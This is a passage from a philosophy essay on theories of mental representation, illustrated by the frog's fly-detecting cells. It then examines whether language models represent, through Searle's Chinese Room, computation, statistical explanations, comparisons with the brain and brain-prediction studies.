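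Dretske's theory shows why the standard is needed. He said that a state R indicates a condition C when C obtains and, under suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Nothing can indicate a fly that isn't there, so indication alone doesn't allow for error. In 1986 he therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

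He found a problem with this in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which in their home waters takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and their evolutionary history fits both descriptions. The frog raises the same problem, because its cells indicate flies only by indicating small, dark, moving things.

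Dretske's answer was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect flies, such as by sound or smell, has no fixed list of nearer signs that its state could represent instead. A frog with only one inborn way to detect flies fails this requirement, so it doesn't determinately represent flies, and snapping at a pellet isn't clearly an error. The requirement has a serious drawback because it also seems to deny determinate content to inborn perceptual systems in general. Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general condition two years later.

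Ruth Millikan started from the part of the animal that uses the state. On her theory, a producer generates a representation and a consumer responds to it. The representation's content is the condition that held when past consumers of that kind succeeded in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. The frog's consumer is the machinery that aims and shoots its tongue, and that machinery exists because it brought in food. The firing therefore means that frog food is present, so the frog is right about the edible bee but wrong about the pellet.

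Critics replied that the same reasoning makes the content absurdly specific. An infected fly never helped a frog, nor did a fly with a crow standing beside it, so perhaps the firing means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answered that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific message only if signals reaching the eye carried that information, and they don't. This deals with the crow example but is less convincing about infection, because if most flies in the pond are healthy, the light from a passing fly makes it probable that healthy food is near.

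Karen Neander avoided these contents by looking at the producer. On her account, a perceptual state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. Nothing in the frog's eye responds to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The firing therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing, and the frog is right about the pellet. Error is still possible, because a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander handled distality by arguing that the frog's visual system came to respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to the objects that reflect it, not the other way round.

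Millikan's and Neander's theories give different answers in Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some kimu an enjoyable brain state that red things trigger. They climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. By Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf this way. Pietroski thought this was plainly wrong, since a red flag amid a crowd of snorf would bring the kimu running, and a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. By Neander's theory, the state means red. Her result seems better for perception, but her theory covers only perceptual states, and Millikan pointed out that thoughts about tomorrow are not caused by tomorrow.

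Fodor objected to the whole approach. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things and all such things are flies. A frog that catches one always catches the other, so the history of selection doesn't seem to settle whether the frog's cells are for flies or for small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and causes can be distinguished even when they always occur together. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, and its dark color didn't help them once they had swallowed it. That is a good answer to Fodor's version, but selection also involved a chain of events: the cells responded to a dark speck, the tongue caught it, the frog absorbed the nutrients, and it went on to have offspring. Millikan and Neander pick different links in this chain. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen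 attempts by defenders of naturalistic theories to deal with this problem and adds another.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, from 2018, keeps the appeal to history and adds two conditions. The system must produce its outcome robustly, in response to several kinds of input and in varied circumstances, and it must do so through internal states that stand in a useful relation to the world, such as correlation. Among the many correlations, Shea picks the one that most directly explains the system's success, or in his terms plays an "unmediated" role. The cells' correlation with dark specks explains how frogs get fed only if we add that dark specks are usually nutritious. Their correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. On Egan's reading of Shea in *Content is pragmatic* (2020), the firing represents a nutritious flying object, so the frog is wrong about the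 pellet. Shea himself thinks nothing in so simple an animal settles whether it represents flies or flying nutritious things, and he sees no harm in leaving this open.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, something with no history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. Swampman would go home, greet Davidson's friends and talk about philosophy, and no one would notice the difference. But nothing selected his parts for anything, so by the standard versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. A frog formed the same way would catch flies as well as any other, but on these theories its cells would represent nothing, so it couldn't be mistaken about a pellet.

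Millikan and Neander accept this and argue that the contrary intuition is unreliable. Everything in nature as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people are used to inferring functions from appearances, and this habit misleads them when they imagine a seemingly impossible accident like Swampman. Millikan and Neander compare the case with water. Someone in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, but on a widely held view such water is impossible. The comparison is weaker for consciousness. If Swampman has the experience of seeing red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like content. A defender of their view has to deny either that an exact physical copy would share Davidson's experiences, as Dretske did, or that experience requires content.

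David Papineau gives a different answer. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what mental states are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts is no counterexample. Peter Schulte objects that if a being could have thoughts without any history of selection, then having thoughts can't consist in having such a history. The objection seems right if teleosemantics is meant to explain what content is, as it usually is by its defenders.

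Some philosophers change the account of function instead. Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so the swamp frog has functions as soon as it exists. But many effects would help an animal in some circumstances, and critics doubt that this notion of function can be made precise without appealing to history.

Shea's answer gives up less, because he counts learning and an organism's own survival as sources of function, alongside evolution. His example is a little wheeled machine that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. It rolls along the bench and always stops at one spot, which happens to have a power source. At first, stopping there is not a success in any sense. Once the machine has recharged there and kept running as a result, stopping short counts as a failure, and a faulty internal reading can explain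 it. The swamp frog would likewise acquire contents soon after its first few meals. Shea still has to accept that its cells represent nothing when they first fire, but that is easier to believe than that they would represent nothing after a lifetime of catching flies. He is also discussing cells and simple mechanisms here, not conscious thoughts.

### Content as structure

Many philosophers would stop the discussion of the frog much earlier. Artiga (2026) describes a dispute between liberal accounts, on which even a simple detector can represent, and stricter ones that demand something more sophisticated. A popular candidate is structural correspondence, the relation between a map and a city. Suppose V is a relation among internal states and H a relation among things in the world. The two structures correspond if there is a function f that pairs each state with a thing so that, for any two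 states,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

On a map, V might be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 5 km of". In the rat's brain, V is the tendency of place cells to fire together, and H is the nearness of the places those cells respond to.

Robert Cummins argued against both resemblance and correlation as the basis of content. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he wrote that representations are supposed to explain how a mind gets into states that correlate with the world. If so, correlation can't also be what makes them representations. He later accepted a structural theory, on which a representation's content is whatever shares its structure.

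Correspondences are too common to settle, on their own, what a representation is about. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. One can define a relation among the three calls that matches this order exactly, but there is no evidence that monkeys learn anything about height from the calls. Almost any two objects can be matched this way if they have enough parts to pair up.

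Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, reply that a correspondence matters only when a system exploits it. They define exploitation causally, so a system exploits a correspondence only if changing the degree of similarity, and nothing else, would change how well the system performs. A monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other calls, so disturbing the relation among them would have no effect. But if a rat's place cells began to fire together in a pattern that no longer matched the layout of the maze, the rat should have more trouble finding the food. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that more similarity helps only up to a point, because a map as detailed as the territory would take too long to use.

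By this standard the frog's firing is a detector with no structural content, because a single cell has no internal layout that could match anything. A bank of such cells, each responding to a different part of the visual field, might correspond to the space in front of the frog. But if each cell only aims the tongue in one direction, the frog doesn't use the relations among the cells, any more than the monkeys do, so the question of whether the frog was wrong about the pellet doesn't arise. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also point out that detectors only react to what is in front of them, while a structural representation can guide action when external cues are missing, as when a rat finds its way without landmarks.

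The exploitation requirement handles the vervet case, but it leaves a puzzle about error. If a map represents whatever shares its structure, then an inaccurate map of Toronto is an accurate map of some other possible city. Cummins separated a representation's content from its target, the thing the system applies it to on a given occasion. The map is in error when the two don't match. Something other than structure then has to fix the target, and the obvious candidate is the job the system is doing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account also relies on function, since they measure success by how well a mechanism does what it is for. Structural theories therefore need something like teleosemantics to explain what a map is a map of.

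### Content as inferential role

Conceptual-role semantics is the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making (Block 1998, *Semantics, conceptual role*). A thought's role includes what it would have led to in other circumstances as well as what it does lead to, but not effects unrelated to meaning. Block notes that if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect isn't part of what they mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of the concept *vixen*. Someone who has this concept is prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal.

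The frog's firing has hardly any role of this kind. It connects the eye to the tongue, but the frog doesn't conclude from it that there is an insect nearby or that something is alive. A conceptual-role theorist would therefore deny that the firing means what "fly" means to a person. The role by itself also doesn't make the response to the pellet a mistake, because the firing has the same consequences whatever set it off. Some versions of the theory add a causal link to the world as a second ingredient of meaning, but they then face the disjunction problem too. "Normativist" versions define meaning by the inferences a thinker ought to make. This allows for errors in reasoning, though it is hard to see what a frog ought to infer.

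Block first recommended the approach for psychology in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), and it faces its most serious difficulty there. A child and an entomologist make very different inferences about flies. If every inference helps determine a concept's content, they have different concepts of a fly, and one person's concept changes after reading a book about insects. A psychologist could then hardly ever say that two people believe the same thing. Aydede (1993) argues that a closely related family of theories either makes each content depend on all the others or provides no way to tell when two people's contents are the same.

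One response is that only a few inferences fix a word's meaning. This works for "and", because someone understands the word if they infer each of *p* and *q* from "*p* and *q*", and "*p* and *q*" from the two together. It works less well for "fly", because a person could be wrong about almost anything they believe about flies and still be thinking about flies. The better reply is that psychology usually needs contents only to be similar, not identical. The child and the entomologist have similar enough beliefs about flies to explain why both will swat the one on the window. But this reply requires a way to match up the parts of two people's networks of beliefs, and there is no agreed method for that.

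### Content as interpretation

All of these theories assume that there is a fact about what the firing represents, independent of how anyone describes it. Daniel Dennett rejected that independence, at least in part. He held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he called the intentional stance. If we suppose that the frog wants to eat and takes the moving speck for food, we can predict where its tongue will go, but we get the same prediction if we suppose that it takes the speck for a fly. Dennett regarded this indeterminacy as harmless and saw no need to choose between the two descriptions. Whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet then depends on which of these equally good descriptions we adopt.

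An obvious objection is that this view attributes content too easily. We can also predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room to be warm, but most people don't think it wants anything. Dennett accepted that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, but he also insisted that the patterns are real. A physicist who calculated the path of every particle in the pond would predict each movement of the frog's tongue, but wouldn't notice that all the movements had something to do with catching food. The stance therefore picks out something objective, but this doesn't establish that any particular cell in the frog has content, because a prediction about the whole animal can succeed whatever its inner workings are.

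Frances Egan does begin with the inner workings. She thinks the internal structures that cognitive scientists describe are real, and denies only that their content is part of the scientific explanation. In her *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she claims that no special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none at all. According to a review of the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, she does allow such states a "mathematical content", given by the function they help to compute. She calls contents such as "fly" a gloss, a convenient way to draw attention to one correlation among many.

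Egan uses the frog to argue against Shea. The cells' firing is caused by a fly, by a small, dark, moving thing, and by a nutritious flying object. All three are objective facts, and Egan sees no sense in which one relation is more direct than the others. An explanation that mentions nutrition looks more direct only because the theorist has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Scientists who study toads have a different purpose, and they describe the corresponding cells as responding to moving, wormlike shapes because that description predicts when the cells fire. On Egan's view, responding to a pellet is a mistake under one gloss but not another, and everything a scientist wants to say about the animal can be said in causal terms.

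Shea argues that what a representation is about doesn't depend on the theorist's interests. Frogs survived because their prey was nutritious, not because it was dark, and correct representations explain success as false ones explain failure. He seems right about that. But dark specks were also part of the frogs' history, and he hasn't shown that the firing can legitimately be used only to explain how frogs got food. Egan's case is strong for the frog, where several descriptions work equally well, but it is less clear that it extends to richer systems. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, a 2025 paper, argues against her that content is part of the theory in some areas of cognitive science, and offers three principles for identifying them. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts her distinction between mathematical and everyday content but thinks the relation between the two explains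 how a perceiver is connected to its surroundings. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, suspects that computation and content are harder to separate than she allows.

### What one would have to find out

The theories require different kinds of evidence, so anyone asking what a state represents has to know which theory they are relying on.

| Theory | What one must find out about a system | In the frog's case |
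|---|---|---|
| Informational | Its correlations: what causes the state, and how reliably | How often flies, bees and pellets set off the cells, and how often each fails to |
| Teleosemantic | Its history: which effects or sensitivities selection or learning preserved | What the firing did for earlier frogs, or for this frog in the past |
| Structural | Its internal geometry: whether relations among its states match relations in the world, and whether performance depends on the match | Whether the frog compares its cells with one another or simply obeys each one |
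| Conceptual-role | Its inferential links: what leads to the state and what it would lead to | Whether the firing affects anything besides the tongue |
| Dennett's | Its predictability: how well one can predict it by treating it as rational | Whether "it wants food" predicts the frog's behaviour in new situations |
| Egan's | Its mechanism, together with the purpose of the person explaining it | How the cells work, and whether one is explaining feeding or vision |

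## Are tokens mere data, and does the comparison with the brain answer that charge?

Every theory of content calls for evidence about a particular system, such as its history or its internal geometry. People who call a language model's vectors "only data" usually think they can skip that work, because the kind of processing a model does already rules out representation. Their argument runs as follows:

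1. Everything a language model does consists of numerical operations on tokens and on vectors computed from them.
2. These operations respond only to form, meaning which numbers are where, and never to what the tokens mean.
3. A system whose operations all respond only to form represents nothing.
4. So a language model represents nothing.

The toy model of "The river bank" confirms the first two premises, because it would have produced the same probabilities if the vector (2, 0, 1) had belonged to a word for cheese. The third premise is the controversial one, and its best-known support comes from John Searle.

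### The Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it, but the program had enough information about restaurants to answer that he did not. Enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

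Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room doing the program's job. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to people outside he does equally well in both languages, but he understands only the English stories. Running the program therefore isn't enough for understanding.

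According to the objection Searle called the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stacks of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand, no part of him does either.

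That last step is weak, because parts of a person often do things that the person doesn't. On many accounts, cells in the visual cortex represent edges, even in people who have never heard of such cells. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that every state in the memorised procedure lacks content. Searle also objected that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. That objection is fair, but it only removes an argument for understanding in the room and doesn't show that there is none.

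Searle's conclusion is also narrower than premise 3. He argued that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, which is a state's being about something. One reason, given in SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, is that the form of symbols can't fix their meaning, because one system of symbols has endlessly many interpretations. But something else might fix it. Many maps consist of ink, even though ink isn't enough by itself to make a map. Premise 3 requires the further claim that a language model has nothing relevant besides its program.

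Searle believed something close to this about digital computers. He thought that a computer's other physical properties were irrelevant, because the same program could run on quite different materials, and that a programmed computer, like a car, understood nothing. But this argument doesn't remove a trained model's history. If engineers copied its weights onto different hardware, they would still be weights that training had selected, and some theories of content hold that such a history matters.

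### Whose meaning is it?

Searle holds that a computer has no intentionality of its own, and that any it seems to have belongs to its programmers and users. Philosophers call content that depends on people in this way derived. A red traffic light, for example, means "stop" only because people agreed that it would. Content is original if a state has it regardless of how anyone interprets that state, as is presumably true of a person's thought about lunch.

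Token numbers have at most derived content, because a tokeniser's designers choose which number labels which piece of text. The words get their meanings from the people who use them. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, argue that common patterns of language use contain much of that meaning, so a model can reproduce the patterns without any mental capacities. Some philosophers whom Millière and Buckner survey think a chatbot's sentences have derived meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, for instance, regard language models as a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from the human writing in the training data.

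Activations are different, because if they represent anything, their content isn't conventional in the way a traffic light's is. No one agreed that (3, 1.5, 0.5) would stand for a riverside, and the users of a chatbot never see its activations. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what an activation carries, which they wouldn't need to do if people had agreed on its content.

One could reply that the content still comes from people indirectly, since engineers chose what to train the model for. Dennett thought this kind of reasoning would make human content derived as well, because natural selection shaped human brains. The parallel isn't exact, since engineers have purposes, unlike natural selection. But a state can exist because of someone's purposes without getting its content from them. For example, parents who have a child to carry on the family business don't thereby decide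 what the child thinks about.

### Does computation depend on an observer?

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle granted that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that this is enough for meaning. About a decade later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he went further and argued that nothing in physics makes something a symbol. As Preston reconstructs the argument, computation consists in syntax, and syntax exists only relative to an observer, so computation does too. Searle thought that a mental state's content does not depend on an observer, and that computation could therefore never be enough to produce it.

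Searle and Hilary Putnam both made the related claim that an observer can find a computation in almost any object. Suppose a machine switches between states A and B once a second, producing the sequence A, B, A, B. A stone warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in the same time, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If "A" means "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and "B" means "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the stone has gone through the same sequence as the machine. This method works for any finite sequence, as long as the object never returns to an earlier state.

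An obvious answer is that this match covers only what actually happened. If the toy model had received "savings" instead of "river", it would have computed (1.5, 3, 0.5). The definitions of "A" and "B" don't specify what the stone would have done with a different input, or what would count as a different input.

In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini (2015) argues that if computing only requires a match between a physical description and a computational one, nearly everything computes, even when the match must also cover causes and what would have happened in other circumstances. He therefore adds a requirement about function. On his account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose functions include manipulating vehicles by a rule that is sensitive to differences between parts of those vehicles. A vehicle here is a physical variable that can enter the system,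 change and leave, and it need not have content. A stone has no such function, so it doesn't compute, whatever definitions an observer chooses.

This account makes no mention of content. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", as Rescorla recalls in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*. Piccinini had already rejected it in *Computation without Representation* (2008), where one of his examples is a computer that alphabetizes meaningless strings of letters. The example defeats the quick argument that a language model must represent because it computes. It doesn't support the claim that the model represents nothing, though, because Piccinini thinks that most computations do manipulate representations. The sorting program works the same way on a list of real names, and those names still refer to people.

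Searle's later argument also causes trouble for the charge it seems to support. If computation exists only relative to an observer, then a model performs numerical operations on tokens only relative to an observer. Premise 1 would then describe how people choose to look at the machine, and could hardly prove that the machine has no content of its own. Dewhurst reverses Searle's picture in *Rejecting the Received View*. He defends Piccinini's account and argues that representation would make computation depend on an observer, so an objective account of computation should leave representation out.

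### A statistical alternative

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Lisa Titus (2024) argues against semantic understanding in language models without relying on premise 3. She proposes a test called the Functioning Criterion, which requires that the workings of a system with semantic understanding be explainable by what its states mean. For the sake of argument, she lets a system pass even if, strictly speaking, only formal properties drive it. She then compares two explanations of a model's behaviour. The first is that its workings track meanings. The second, which she calls the Statistical Hypothesis, is that they track only statistics about which pieces of text occur together, and that the output looks meaningful because human writers place words according to their meanings. She prefers the second because it is simpler.

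Titus accepts that the vectors carry information about meaning. Older systems such as Word2Vec, which learned one vector per word by predicting nearby words, could complete some analogies by arithmetic. To complete "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to ...", researchers solved

$$\text{vec(Switzerland)} - \text{vec(Swiss)} = \text{vec(Cambodia)} - x$$

and looked for the word whose vector lay closest to $x$. One version of Word2Vec got 55% of the semantic analogies right and 59% of the grammatical ones. Titus's point is that information can be present in a system without the system's having the function of carrying it.

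Titus's best example concerns a puzzle from psychology about a woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Bhatia averaged the vectors for the words in Linda's description, using three systems. Each time the average was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller", and he suggested that people's judgements might depend on similar vectors. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur near "feminist" more often than near "bank teller", so word statistics alone would produce the result, whether or not anything in the system is sensitive to what a feminist is.

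That is convincing for Linda, but it is harder to extend to a chatbot. Most long prompts have never occurred before, so there are no recorded frequencies for what follows them, and the model has to estimate what would come next. It might do so by computing states that track meaning, and then the two explanations would be compatible. Titus thinks that experiments on models' inner workings are a promising way to investigate this possibility, but that an analysis of BERT had not provided strong evidence for it, and that ChatGPT's further training had probably not changed this. Her objection therefore rests on the evidence so far, and better experiments could overturn it, whereas the argument from form, if sound, would make such experiments pointless.

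### The reply from the brain

Many people answer premise 3 by pointing out that neurons don't respond to meaning either. The blogger jackmastermind gives the popular version in *How do you think brains work?*, calling each neuron "extremely dumb". When enough chemicals reach a neuron, small gates open, sodium ions rush in, and the neuron fires and releases chemicals of its own. Even a place cell in a rat's brain fires because of what other cells release onto it, and it has no contact with the maze. So one can make an argument about brains with the same form as the argument about models.

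| Step | About the model | About the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything it does consists of numerical operations on tokens and vectors | Everything it does consists of electrical and chemical events in and between cells |
| 2 | These respond only to which numbers are where | These respond only to the charges and chemicals present at each cell |
| 3 | Whatever responds only to form represents nothing | Whatever responds only to local physical conditions represents nothing |
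| 4 | So the model represents nothing | So the brain represents nothing |

Few people accept the conclusion about the brain. Anyone who rejects it but accepts the conclusion about the model has to find a relevant difference between the brain and the model.

Some of Searle's critics had imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who reproduces the pattern of firing by opening and shutting valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepted that the brain is a machine, but concluded that it produces thought through its causal powers, as a plant produces sugar through its chemistry, and that the pattern of activity isn't enough by itself. On this view, the argument about the brain fails at step 3, because neurons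 have causal powers that go beyond any formal pattern.

This position is consistent, but it has a large gap. Searle didn't identify which causal powers matter, and he treated it as an empirical question whether something without human biochemistry could have them. He also didn't explain how any chemical power makes a thought be about rivers rather than money. Sodium ions seem no better able to do that than voltages in a chip. Until someone identifies the right causal powers and explains how they give a thought its subject, critics can assert that language models lack them but can't show it.

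In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that chatbots have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) see dismissals of this sort as cases of a more general mistake, which they call the "just an X" fallacy. They collect examples from journalists and scientists, several of whom describe language models as "autocomplete on steroids". Even if a model is autocomplete, it takes a further argument to show that it is just autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he isn't just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting is made of pigments in oil, and a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton. These descriptions are true but leave out what makes the objects valuable.

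Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful sceptic, who claims that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This seems too quick, because a sceptic can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, such as which words the model produces after which prompts, and then ask whether content adds anything to the explanation, as Ramsey's job-description challenge does. Their better response is that, as far as they know, no one has managed an explanation of that kind for either language models or the human brain.

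People commit what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy" when they argue that pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the model only predicts tokens and can't reason. The argument ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. jackmastermind compares pretraining to evolution, which rewarded brains for producing babies without making that the only thing brains do.

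The reply from the brain refutes premise 3, unless Searle or someone else can supply the missing difference. It blocks the inference from "the model only performs numerical operations" to "the model represents nothing", but it doesn't prove that the model represents anything. Stomach cells also respond only to local physical conditions, and digestion isn't about anything. Gomes and Shyam (2024) likewise argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that the slogan "LLMs can only predict next-tokens" doesn't imply any fundamental limit on cognition, but add that this implies nothing positive about what current models can do.

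### Differences between brains and models

The comparison would fail if brains had something that content requires and models lacked it. Critics have suggested several candidates.

People chose the words in a model's training text for what they mean, whereas nobody chose the light that reaches the retina for its meaning. This difference is central for Titus and for Durt and colleagues because it lets them explain a model's fluency by the abilities of the writers. But the difference is about where the information comes from, and a receiver may still represent what it gets second-hand. Everything that people now think about Napoleon depends on what others wrote or said. Gomes and Shyam, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, argue that knowledge can rest on previous knowledge as well as on direct acquaintance, and that centuries of writing have stored a great deal of knowledge in text.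 Unlike a model trained only on text, however, a reader of history has seen horses and hats. Whether such a model could ever connect words to things is what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the grounding problem.

A second difference is that animals act on what they perceive and then perceive the results. A rat that mistakes its position bumps into a wall and can correct itself. In pretraining, a wrong prediction changes the model's weights but has no effect on the training text. Chatbots have a narrow feedback loop, because the program feeds each chosen token back in, and some models can also run code they have written and read the output. How much this difference matters depends on the theory. Millière and Buckner note that Block's conceptual-role semantics originally required states to mediate between sensory input and behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward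 sense.

Followers of Searle can't appeal to this second difference. Some of his critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving arms. He replied that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of them from the camera without his knowing it, and would understand no more than before. If he is right, a loop of perception and action adds nothing to a system that runs a program. Otherwise, the man's ignorance is a poor guide to whether the larger system's states are about anything, and the original thought experiment is much weaker.

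Brains and models also have different histories. Evolution favoured brains that helped animals survive and reproduce, while pretraining favours weights that predict text. This difference matters for teleosemantic theories, but it bears mainly on what a model's states represent. Millière and Buckner think the pressure to predict the next token strongly favours states that track the grammatical roles of words, since a model that doesn't track whether the subject is plural will produce the wrong verb form. If so, training has given some states the function of carrying information about grammar. Their subject would be grammar rather than flies or rivers, but they could still misrepresent it.

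Titus also raises a difference in evidence. People have good reason to assume that other humans work much as they do, because humans share an evolutionary history and have similar nervous systems. They can extend this assumption, with more caution, to animals, but not to language models. A fluent answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person. She is right, and pointing out that neurons are also simple doesn't weaken her point.

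### Do researchers agree that brains represent?

The comparison with the brain assumes that brains contain representations. A minority of psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers doubt that the notion is needed, and even researchers who use it seem unsure how to apply it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, 736 of whom completed the questionnaire. Participants read short accounts of brain recordings made while people looked at pictures of things such as faces and houses. They then rated six descriptions of the brain's activity from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that it represents the stimulus, carries information about it, is about it, responds to it, processes it, or identifies it.

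The survey contained four studies. In the first three, different participants read different versions of the account.

| What the account described | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|
| A single neuron, or a whole brain area, that responds to faces | Very little difference |
| An area that responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the effect was too small to be significant |
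| An area whose activity merely matches the presence of faces, or one that also feeds a wider network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
| An area for faces that responds, once, to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresents |

A very large majority of Favela and Machery's respondents said that cognition involves representations. Yet in the first study, when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether the brain activity represented a face, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Both neuroscientists and psychologists were more comfortable with "responds to" and "processes", which describe only causes and effects. Favela and Machery suggest that the concept of representation is imprecise, and that scientists might have to reform it or give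 it up.

Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, called that conclusion premature, because a concept can be useful to scientists without sorting brain activity neatly into what represents and what doesn't. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* defends a similar view with the example of place cells. Their firing correlates with both an animal's location and the direction it is about to turn, but researchers describe the cells as representing location. On this view, such descriptions are justified because they help researchers build models of the brain's causal structure, and philosophers can explain how they help without first defining representation.

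The participants' caution may also have been reasonable, because a short account of one brain area leaves out most of what a theory of content would require, such as what the area's activity did for the animal in the past. The third study fits this explanation less well. Its researchers supplied evidence that a wider network used the activity, which is close to what Harding and Yetman ask for, but this made no detectable difference to whether people said "represents".

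These doubts don't save the charge against language models. If brains represent, premise 3 is false. If they don't, premise 3 may be true, but "it only processes data" is then no longer a complaint about machines in particular, because it applies equally to brains. The doubts do weaken a more ambitious argument, that a model's activation must share the known content of a brain state because it resembles that state.

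### Predicting brain activity from a model

Several research groups have tried to measure such resemblances. They record brain activity while people read or listen to sentences, then give the same sentences to a language model. For each recording site, they fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict the brain activity there, and test it on sentences they left out of the fitting. They usually compare its accuracy with the best that the noise in the recordings allows.

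*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) tested 43 models in this way. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in people's responses to sentences. Titus cites the study as an example of using language models to help explain the mechanisms behind human abilities. But prediction is a form of correlation. The loudness of a recorded voice would predict some of the activity in a listener's auditory cortex, but that wouldn't show that the recording understands the speaker. The researchers also fit the weighted sum themselves, so a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information that makes the prediction possible.

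Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) also questioned what produced the high scores. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, they reanalysed three datasets from the earlier work. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly before and after, so if researchers divide neighbouring sentences at random between fitting and testing, they can predict the test data from closeness in time. A simple feature that captured only this closeness did better than the language models. When the team instead held back continuous blocks of text for testing, untrained models predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position could predict in scans of people reading short passages. Those two features, together with fixed word vectors that mostly ignore context, accounted for most of what a trained model predicted. A small remainder depended on word senses and sentence structure.

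To find out what kind of ability the match reflects, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models of eight sizes through training and compared their brain scores with their performance on language tests. The scores tracked the models' command of linguistic rules more closely than they tracked world knowledge and reasoning, which continued to improve later in training. The similarity between these models and the brain's language areas may therefore have more to do with how sentences fit together than with what they describe.

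## Does a language model retrieve stored text or compute its answers?

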